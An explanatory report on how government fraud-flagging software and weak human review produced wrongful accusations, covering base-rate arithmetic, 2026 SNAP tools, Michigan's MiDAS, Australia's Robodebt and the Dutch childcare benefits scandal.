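# Wrongful Flags and Failed Human Review in Government AI Systems

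## How flagging systems work and how their errors are counted

Tax offices, benefits agencies, road authorities and police forces handle far more cases than their staff can read closely, so they use software to pick out people to investigate, stop paying, fine or arrest. They usually state that a human official makes the final decision. A *flag* is the output that marks a person or case as suspect and sends it on for review or action. A *false positive*, or wrongful flag, is a flag on someone who has done nothing wrong or who is entitled to the money they receive.

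"Regulator" here means any public body that checks, enforces or decides on people's cases, from a food-assistance office to a police force, and not only a body that supervises an industry.

### Four kinds of tool

Officials and journalists tend to call all flagging software AI, but much of it is simpler. The simplest tools apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance, such as "flag any claim above this amount". Sterling Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described one in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, his January testimony to a US House subcommittee. On the advice of the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, the Small Business Administration screened all the pandemic loans it had made under one program before September 2020 with a tool that was "just looking for indicators, not using AI". The agency identified $4.7 billion in loans that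 had gone to ineligible recipients or were used for unauthorized purposes.

Data matching compares two sets of records and flags people whose entries disagree, but it doesn't show why they disagree. GAO auditors matched recipients of a health-insurance tax credit against federal death records. In preliminary results that Thomas cited, they found over 58,000 recipients listed as dead, about 0.4 percent of recipients in 2023. In 7,000 of these cases, the reported date of death came before enrollment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the date is wrong. The others may include people who died after enrolling and whose families had not yet cancelled the policy.

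A risk-scoring model ranks cases by their estimated chance of fraud or error. Machine-learning versions find statistical relationships in past cases and apply them to new ones. The Small Business Administration and a contractor introduced such a model in November 2020 to rate applications for loan forgiveness, and used it to clear batches of low-risk loans that an automated screen had already flagged. Agencies can therefore use scores to clear cases as well as to flag them. A high score means that a case resembles past cases that somebody labeled as bad, and is not evidence of what the applicant did.

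Some image recognition tools classify what a photograph or video shows, such as a phone in a driver's hand. Others compare a face with a database of faces and return the closest matches. Like risk-scoring models, these tools usually produce a number, and the authority has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more real offenders but also flags more innocent people.

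### From data to appeal

Whatever the tool, a case follows roughly the same path: data, flag, human review, action, notice, appeal. It can go wrong at every point.

The data may be out of date, mistyped or about somebody else. Accurate data may also conflict, because two agencies define income differently or record it over different periods. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) gives the example of a person who reports slightly different incomes on two aid applications and loses a benefit for which they qualify. At the flagging step, a rule may misstate the law, or a model may have learned to repeat the mistakes of earlier investigators.

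*Human review* is the step at which an official examines a flagged case, before or after the authority acts. The GAO calls an arrangement "human in the loop" when the software only recommends and a person decides. A *solely automated decision* is one with legal or similarly serious effect in which no human takes a meaningful part. Some laws attach special duties to these decisions, so whether the duties apply can depend on what the reviewer actually does.

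*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output and discount evidence against it. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two forms that researchers have observed in settings such as aviation: users overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The second form turns wrongful flags into harm. The strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. In one randomized experiment, people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort.

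*Rubber-stamping* is approving a system's output without examining the case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), quoting earlier work, attributes it to officials "not having the time, context or skills" for an adequate decision. It can occur without *automation bias*, which is giving the system's output too much weight. A reviewer with automation bias may read the whole file and still defer to the flag, while one who distrusts the software may approve the flag because they have only ninety seconds per case. More time would help the second reviewer but might do little for the first. Reviewers can also show *selective adherence*, following the system's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe about the kind of person in the file. The usual statistic on reviewers is the *override rate*, the share of outputs they reject. A low rate is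 ambiguous because the flags may be good or the reviewers may not be examining the cases.

A wrongful flag is different from a wrongful decision. If an official clears the flag quickly, the person may never hear of it. But if the authority suspends payment while the case waits in a queue, the person goes without money before anyone has decided the case. Thomas warns that false positives can "delay or deny payments to rightful recipients". A correct flag can also lead to a wrongful decision, as when the software finds a real discrepancy in someone's income and an official treats an honest mistake as fraud.

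After the agency makes a decision, it sends a notice, which the recipient may appeal. The notice may go to an old address, or state a debt without the data behind it. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people whom Michigan had falsely accused of fraud, said in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that people on benefits have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or cannot meet a tight deadline. Those who do appeal need an explanation to argue against. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked. That system allocated care and did not flag suspects, but a judge hearing an appeal against a flag also cannot test reasoning that the agency cannot explain.

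### Why most flags can be wrong

The *base rate* is the share of the population that has the problem the authority is looking for. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent or eligible people whom the system flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. The last two measures have different denominators, but a low false positive rate is easy to confuse with high precision because both seem to describe how often the system is right.

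In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are wrong. Its software flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones. A reviewer then examines every flag, clearing 70 percent of those on correct claims and upholding 90 percent of those on wrong claims.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
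| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Acted on after review | 1,440 | 1,470 | 2,910 |

Precision is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25 percent, so about three in four flags fall on people whose claims are correct. This happens because correct claims far outnumber incorrect ones, and 5 percent of 98,000 is 4,900, while 80 percent of 2,000 is 1,600. The agency could still advertise a false positive rate of 5 percent, or say that the software sorts 94.7 percent of claims correctly, although software that flagged nobody would sort 98 percent correctly.

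Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of wrong claims that the system detects and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same software can perform respectably on a common problem and badly on a rare one. With a base rate of 10 percent, its precision rises to 64 percent, and with a base rate of 0.5 percent it falls to about 7 percent. At the original 2 percent, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5 to about 1.6 percent for half of the flags to be right.

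The reviewer in this example is diligent. She rejects 55 percent of all flags, including 3,430 wrongful ones. If she had approved every flag, the agency would have acted against 4,900 people with correct claims and 1,600 with wrong ones. Her review reduces those numbers to 1,470 and 1,440. It prevents most of the wrongful actions, but slightly more than half of the remaining actions are against people whose claims were correct. The agency also misses 560 wrong claims, 400 that the software never flagged and 160 that she cleared by mistake.

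Low base rates also make it harder to build an accurate tool. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that because fraud is uncommon, programmers lack good data for detecting it, so their tools produce many false positives and false negatives.

### Why the true error rate is often unknown

The table treats the 2,000 wrong claims as known, but an agency seldom knows which claims are wrong. Its staff rarely check unflagged cases, so the wrong claims that the system missed go uncounted. Without that count, nobody can work out the base rate or the share of wrong claims that the system detects.

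For flagged cases, the "truth" on file is often the reviewer's verdict. In the example, the agency would record 2,910 of 6,500 flags as upheld, an apparent precision of 45 percent when the real figure is 25 percent. If the agency then trained its next model on those records, it would be using 1,470 correct claims labeled "wrong". Thomas warns that incorrect labels in historical data can lead to false results, and that with too many of them, staff could spend more time finding the software's mistakes than the software saves them. The GAO's remedy is "ground truth" data, meaning cases whose real status someone has reliably established. Successful appeals provide a little of this data, but only about people who managed to appeal.

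Published totals of improper payments have a similar weakness, because federal law requires US agencies to count a payment as improper when they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper. The totals therefore combine known errors with payments that may have been proper. Fraud is even harder to count because it depends on intent, and a court or other tribunal has to determine whether it occurred. The GAO estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud.

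Agencies can avoid this problem by drawing cases at random, regardless of flags, and checking them thoroughly. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs with the states, already does this. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, state reviewers examine about 50,000 cases a year, interviewing the households and verifying their circumstances from several sources, and federal staff re-review about half of the cases. In June, USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025.

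Even this figure cannot simply replace *b* in the formula, because it is a share of benefit money, not of households, and it adds underpayments to overpayments. It also leaves out errors below a dollar threshold, which was $57 for 2025 according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). It is not a fraud rate either, since the department describes the errors as largely unintentional mistakes by households or state agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* listed the lack of any rate for recipient fraud among the program's known problems.

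### Food assistance in 2026

US states are now buying flagging software for SNAP, under financial pressure. The tax-and-spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ends full federal funding of the benefits for many states. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6 percent or more could have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of its benefit costs, depending on the rate, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Nine states had error rates below 6 percent in 2025.

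Michigan, whose rate was nearly 10 percent, has a tool called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told state senators in March that staff could check relatively few cases by hand and that the tool would let them scan every one. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that he cited 17,500 reviews in three months and more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors" from about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 per case read. These figures do not show how many of the potential errors were real.

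Knezek first described the tool as a way to find the cases most likely to contain a payment error, but later in the same hearing he said that it let the department "target the ones that are most likely for fraud". The difference matters because of base rates. Payment errors are common in SNAP, so a flag for a possible payment error may well be right. If deliberate fraud is much rarer, the same flag will usually be wrong when read as a sign of fraud. Even an honest error costs the household money, because recipients have to repay overpayments and states typically deduct the money from later monthly benefits, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

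Nevada uses a risk-scoring model from the software company SAS. Each month it scores the state's benefit determinations by their likelihood of error and the money at stake, and caseworkers review the highest-scoring ones first. SAS (2026) reported that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many flagged households were receiving the right amount. Nevada has said that the system has caused no erroneous denials or delays, according to Suzanne Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for a separate machine-learning system.

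Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers, not software, make the decisions. Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags cases. The state could measure this error rate at modest cost by running the tool on the randomly selected cases that its quality-control reviewers have already checked and comparing the flags with their findings.

The penalty gives states little reason to look for eligible people they wrongly turned away, because the payment error rate does not count them. A state can therefore improve its score while refusing more eligible people. Quality-control staff do review denials, terminations and suspensions, and USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table of "case and procedural error rates" reports on these cases separately. The 2024 rates were 18.4 percent in Idaho, 49.8 percent in Michigan and 82.3 percent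 in Georgia. These rates overstate the share of people wrongly refused because they include procedural faults, and they do not count toward the penalty.

In the summer of 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked the state for its records on the tool. Phil Mayer, a staff attorney at the group, told Michigan Public that he wanted evidence that the tool works and to know whether it makes more mistakes on applications that are complicated or come from second-language speakers. The group had a local reason to ask, since another Michigan agency had automated its search for unemployment fraud in 2013.

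## Michigan and Australia: fraud and debt notices issued without a human check

From October 2013 to August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could flag a claimant, enter a finding of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it without anybody looking at the case. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's federal government ran a scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. Both systems compared records and applied fixed rules written by people, without using machine learning. Both relied on a rule that spread earnings evenly over a long period, including weeks in which the person may have earned nothing.

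### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

MiDAS cost $47 million and replaced a thirty-year-old computer system. When the agency adopted MiDAS, it also cut its workforce by a third and kept almost none of its fraud investigators, according to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026).

The contractor CSG Government Solutions had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff considered such determinations too punitive. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted this recommendation in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling in a suit that five claimants brought against contractors and agency officials. The ruling also describes in detail how the system worked.

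Under Michigan law, fraud in an unemployment claim requires an overpayment and an intentional, material misrepresentation or omission that caused it. MiDAS could look for overpayments by comparing records, but it had no programming that could establish intent. The agency instead used rules to infer intent from claimants' answers to a form or their failure to answer it.

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported wages every quarter. MiDAS flagged a case when a claimant had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. This happens to anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter and claims benefits right away, so the flag alone was weak evidence of fraud.

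To check whether the wages and benefits overlapped, the agency asked employers to itemize earnings for each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If an employer didn't, MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly across them. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record earnings of $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have concealed $4,000 of wages during the eight weeks she claimed benefits.

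The formula's effect is visible in the agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, which listed her wages as exactly $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. That identical figure for 13 weeks was an estimate, not evidence of what she earned in any one week. The agency charged her $4,706 for overpayments and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't settle whether she had concealed any earnings.

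After raising a flag, MiDAS generated a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence received it in their online account, along with a generic email that asked them to check the account but did not mention eligibility or fraud. The others received it by post at their last known address. MiDAS searched back six years, so it sent forms to people whose benefits had ended long before and who had little reason to open the account. The agency did not check whether old addresses were still valid, and it kept writing to addresses from which the post office had returned its letters. The District Court's account of the evidence shows that the agency did send messages telling people to check their accounts, though these often gave no indication of what was at stake. This corrects Gilman, who relied on an earlier appeals ruling in writing that the agency sent no such emails or letters.

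The form asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers, including "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason". Three answers led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied any intent in the first question. These were "I needed the money", that somebody else had filed the claim for them, and that somebody else had certified it for them.

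MiDAS also entered a finding of fraud by default against people who had not replied within 10 days online or 14 days by post. In 2015, the US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation findings it reviewed in Michigan came from unreturned questionnaires.

The agency then demanded the overpayment, a penalty, and interest of 1 percent a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500 and four times as much otherwise. Claimants received two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers. One explained the supposed overpayment. In the other, the agency accused them of misleading it on purpose but gave no reason for thinking so. They had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and then requests to intercept state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took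 money from their wages.

The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires to a house where her former husband lived and which she said she had left in 2011. It collected $5,983.71 from her tax refund and wages between 2014 and 2016. Patti Jo Cahoo had a weaker complaint about notice. Someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted to regularly deleting the agency's emails. The agency charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty, but it overturned its finding in 2017 because failing to answer a form does not prove fraud.

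Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. It is unclear how many claimants the charges drove into bankruptcy. Gilman, drawing on different earlier accounts, gives the number as more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another.

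### What the state found when it looked again

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants sued state officials in federal court. That November the Department of Labor reported that Michigan's practices violated federal law. Among other faults, the agency had found willful misrepresentation without having staff assess credibility or intent, and had sometimes used estimated wages to establish overpayments.

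State staff then began re-examining the findings, starting with the fully automated ones. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that by the end of 2016 staff had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. Most accounts of MiDAS take their 93 percent error rate from these figures. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017).

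The review then covered cases in which staff had played some part. The agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 of roughly 28,000 such cases. Reviewers had reversed 47.5 percent of these. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results in August, with lower reversal rates for both groups.

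| | Decided by computer | Reversed | Some staff involvement | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 22,427 | 93% | | |
| May 2017 | | | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% | 22,589 | 44% |

Across both groups, the agency reversed about 70 percent of its fraud findings, or about 44,000 cases. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals and are not in the table. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

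A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have owed the original overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unreturned questionnaire, so some of the 93 percent reflects their rejection of a procedure, not necessarily new information about the claimant. The figure is a reasonable measure of how often MiDAS wrongly accused people of fraud, but it overstates how often the software was wrong about overpayments.

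The agency settled the federal suit in February 2017. Under the terms it set out in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff would investigate each potential fraud, the agency would send notices by post as well as email, and employers would supply wages in a form it could assign to particular weeks. The agency would also delay collection while an appeal was pending. It said it was already doing all of these things.

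### The Bauserman case

Refunds returned the money the agency had taken but did not compensate anyone for the months without it. A second lawsuit, in the state courts, concerned whether claimants could get damages.

Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 while the protest was still unresolved. In September the agency finally read what he had submitted, concluded that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money.

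The case then spent years on preliminary questions. Claimants had six months to sue, and in 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals dismissed the case as filed too late. The state's Supreme Court partly revived it in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the agency first took a person's property, not when it sent the notice. Under that ruling, Bauserman and a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, could continue with their claims, but a third plaintiff could not. The ruling also excluded everyone whose property was first taken before March 9, 2015.

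In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three for the claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that people can seek money from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. She found that neither exception applied. The appeals process in the unemployment statute was not an adequate remedy because the plaintiffs were challenging how the agency had taken their property, not a decision about benefits. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the majority had replaced an older test when nobody had asked it to, and she would have denied damages under the older test.

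The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Of 8,205 eligible people, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). About $6.6 million went to lawyers' fees. The claimants' lawyers said every eligible claimant would receive more than the agency had seized from them, and 969 people who had suffered hardship such as eviction or bankruptcy were to get a further $4,131 on average. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, so fewer than one in ten shared in the settlement.

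The suit before Judge Lawson produced less. He saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures failed basic requirements of due process, but refused to let the five plaintiffs represent everyone with a fraud finding from the period. Some people had received a confusing notice and others none at all, and the wage formula had affected only some of them. Gilman reports that the courts eventually dismissed the state officials from the case and that two contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000. Disputes over the agency's collections continued after MiDAS's automatic findings ended. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a state judge approved a $55 million settlement with people who said the agency had improperly clawed back their benefits without notice.

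### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's scheme made the same arithmetic mistake over a longer period. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. It began as a pilot that year and looked for overpayments from the 2010–11 financial year onward.

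The department compared the income people had reported to it with tax office records. Entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held an annual total. If a recipient did not supply more detail, the system divided the annual total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

For example, a worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a tax year, then lose her job and receive benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income for that period. The tax office's records show income of A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

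The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Under a simplified test that takes 50 cents off the payment for every dollar above A$150 a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$425 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 altogether. She owes nothing. In general, if a person earns *Y* in a year and works in *w* of the 26 fortnights, averaging shifts

*Y* × (26 − *w*) / 26

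into fortnights when they did no work. The shift is zero only for someone who works in every fortnight, and even then the average is wrong if the pay varies.

Besides being unfair, averaging can miss real overpayments. Under the same simplified test, someone who stays on benefits all year and earns A$300 in alternate fortnights should lose A$75 of their benefit in each of those fortnights. Their average income is A$150 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the calculation shows no overpayment.

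It was odd to assume that people on benefits had steady earnings, since many claim because their work is irregular or has just ended. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially at risk. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, while the academic year follows the calendar. A student who received benefits until December and started a full-time job in January would have the new salary averaged back over the months of study. Whiteford had raised the problem in 2017, and he told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

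### From compliance officers to recipients

Before Robodebt, the department already used tax data to look for mismatches, and staff sometimes averaged income. But a compliance officer examined the discrepancy before the department raised a debt. The officer could seek pay records from the employer and had to establish whether the person owed anything.

Robodebt removed most of this work and gave the rest to recipients. According to BTW Media, the department expected them to enter their past pay online or get the records from their employers, and if they didn't, the system could use the average. Somebody asked in 2016 about a casual job in 2010 might have thrown away the payslips, and the business might have closed. An officer with legal powers and the employer's contact details could find those records much more easily than a former casual worker. Recipients still had a right to a review,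 but they had to use it to show that they didn't owe a debt the government had never proved.

The website's design made the problem worse. Some people clicked a "next" button without realizing that this accepted the department's figures, according to research that Gilman cites, and it was nearly impossible to reach a human decision-maker. People took out loans, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to pay. At least three suicides are linked to the scheme, and later research has traced its effects on health and trust in government.

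About 526,000 people received an illegitimate Robodebt notice between 2016 and 2019, according to a count that Gilman quotes. The notices claimed that a person had been overpaid and had to repay the money. Robodebt had to establish only the overpayment, not anyone's intent, and it failed to do so. The notices did not allege fraud, although Gilman describes the recipients as accused of it and many of them felt that they were. MiDAS did record a finding of deliberate dishonesty, with a penalty attached.

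### Warnings and tribunal losses

According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023), lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation the department was responsible for. The proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law.

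By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism. In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, began to rule that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions, and perhaps to a court. The department accepted each loss and kept applying the same method to everyone else. Thousands of people could therefore receive notices of a kind that the tribunal had already rejected, with no published ruling from which they could learn this.

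In 2018 the Department of Social Services sought advice from an outside law firm, whose draft concluded that averaging income in this way had no proper legal basis. The department left the advice as a draft. The scheme changed only when recipients challenged it in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

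A human reviewer in each case would have helped some recipients, particularly if the reviewer had telephoned employers. But by 2017 tribunal members were examining individual files and finding the error, and the department was unwilling to apply their conclusions beyond the person who had appealed.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found that welfare fraud was minuscule (less than 0.1 percent of cases, according to Gilman) and that ministers had given the public a very different impression. She recommended, among other things, a new legal framework for automated decisions.

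The government had already announced refunds for more than 380,000 people in May 2020. Gilman puts the total at about A$1.8 billion, which probably includes debts the government cancelled as well as money it paid back. A first class action settlement followed, which paid group members about A$112 million in 2022 on top of their refunds.

Gordon Legal, the firm that brought the class action, appealed that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed much more about what officials knew. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives its full value as A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The court approved it on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

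About 125,000 people registered and will share the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. It is the largest class action settlement in Australian history, but fewer than a quarter of those who were sent a notice will get a share. As in Michigan, people had to come forward to be compensated, although the government had known whom to send the original notices to. Robodebt, which was meant to save money, cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

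The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred when the parties announced the new settlement in 2025, according to the Mansfield Courier.

### How much difference staff made in Michigan

In Michigan's review, the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that the computer made alone and 44 percent of those in which staff took part. The comparison is rough, but the error rate was about half as high when staff took part. A 44 percent error rate is still very bad for findings of fraud. If it had applied to all 62,784 cases in the final review, the agency would have had to reverse about 27,600 of them.

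The gap may overstate how much the staff helped. Cases were not assigned to them at random, and those that reached an investigator may have had better evidence from the start, such as an employer's protest or an answered questionnaire. Reviewers also overturned every finding based on an unreturned form, which probably raised the reversal rate for the automated group.

It is unclear which findings the computer made alone and which involved a person. In its final review, the agency classed 64 percent of the findings as resolved by computer. But Judge Lawson noted an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent might have come from what the claimants in the first federal suit called "auto-adjudication". The division depends largely on what counts as human involvement. The claimants in Judge Lawson's case first alleged that there was hardly any human review, and later argued instead that the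 review was cursory.

The system recorded who moved a case from one stage to the next, and entered "batch" when the software did it. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers he had given on paper two years earlier and opened the investigation. About four hours later, the case went from "pending adjudication" to closed under the entry "batch", yet an agency employee swore that she had decided it. When staff did decide cases, they used the same decision trees as the software, so they could be expected to reach the same answer from the same data.

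The agency's May 2017 progress report is more informative because it gives reasons for the 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff either had not noticed that the weekly figures were estimates or had not been in a position to object. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5 percent. Most of the errors that remained after staff involvement therefore came from one rule, which the agency could have dropped for everyone at once.

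In another 15 percent of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, relevant information had reached the agency after the decision. Reviewers found that there had been no overpayment in only 5 percent. Reading the file more carefully would probably not have been enough in most of these cases. Somebody had to ask the employer which weeks the claimant had worked, or ask the claimant what had happened, and wait for an answer before deciding.

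Michelle Davison's case had far more human involvement than most. An employee opened the investigation in October 2014, and MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an address in Flint. She did not reply. In November the post office returned a separate notice sent to the same address. In December she called the agency about her online account and gave a new address, a homeless shelter. Nobody sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 an examiner found her guilty of fraud, and his manager approved the decision. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

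## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 its benefits office, Toeslagen, used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. An official then reviewed the flagged claims, a step that Robodebt and Michigan's automatic findings lacked, so the model didn't itself decide whether anyone kept their benefit. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and people disagree about how much of the harm came from the model.

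### All or nothing

The Dutch government covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It pays up to 96 percent for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Toeslagen pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so a parent who earns more than expected has to repay part of the benefit.

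Parents must also pay a share of the cost, and until October 2019 Toeslagen treated this payment as a condition for receiving any benefit. A parent who paid that share late or only in part, or whose childcare contract lacked a signature, could lose the entire benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, or €13,500. She should pay the other €1,500 but pays only €1,200. Under the strict reading, she must repay the full €13,500 because she is €300 short. A richer family with the same bill and shortfall would owe about €5,000, because it had received less. The rule therefore created the largest debts for the parents least able to pay them.

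The law had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the strict reading for years, so a parent could lose even after proving that her mistake was small. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that Toeslagen could consider whether a demand was proportionate in the individual case.

Toeslagen made some debts harder to repay by recording "intent or gross negligence" against the parent. Parents with this label couldn't get the standard repayment plan, which let people pay what they could for two years and then wrote off the rest. Amnesty International reports that parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters received the label by default if they owed more than €3,000, without any check on intent. This fixed rule was meant to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. In 2020 the government said it was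 unclear whether officials had followed a memo recommending the €3,000 threshold. Toeslagen's 2024 study of what happened to people after the model flagged them, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, acknowledges that in some periods a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label.

### How the model chose claims

Toeslagen's "risk classification model" scored claims for childcare and housing benefit every month from April 2013 to November 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how it worked. Staff built the model from claims that officials had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They later added claims that the model had flagged and others they had drawn at random.

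The model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring claims to officials and chose how many to send based on how many staff were free, so whether a claim was checked could depend on how busy staff were that month. The number of claims sent is unclear. The Dutch data protection authority put it at 100 a month, but Toeslagen's own records for 2014 to 2019 show an average of roughly 370 a month for childcare benefit alone.

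The indicators for childcare benefit included income, existing benefit debts, age, number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. A small personal contribution often raised the score considerably, because officials had found more errors in those claims. Parents on low incomes owe the smallest contributions, so the model tended to pick out the families for whom the all-or-nothing rule was most expensive.

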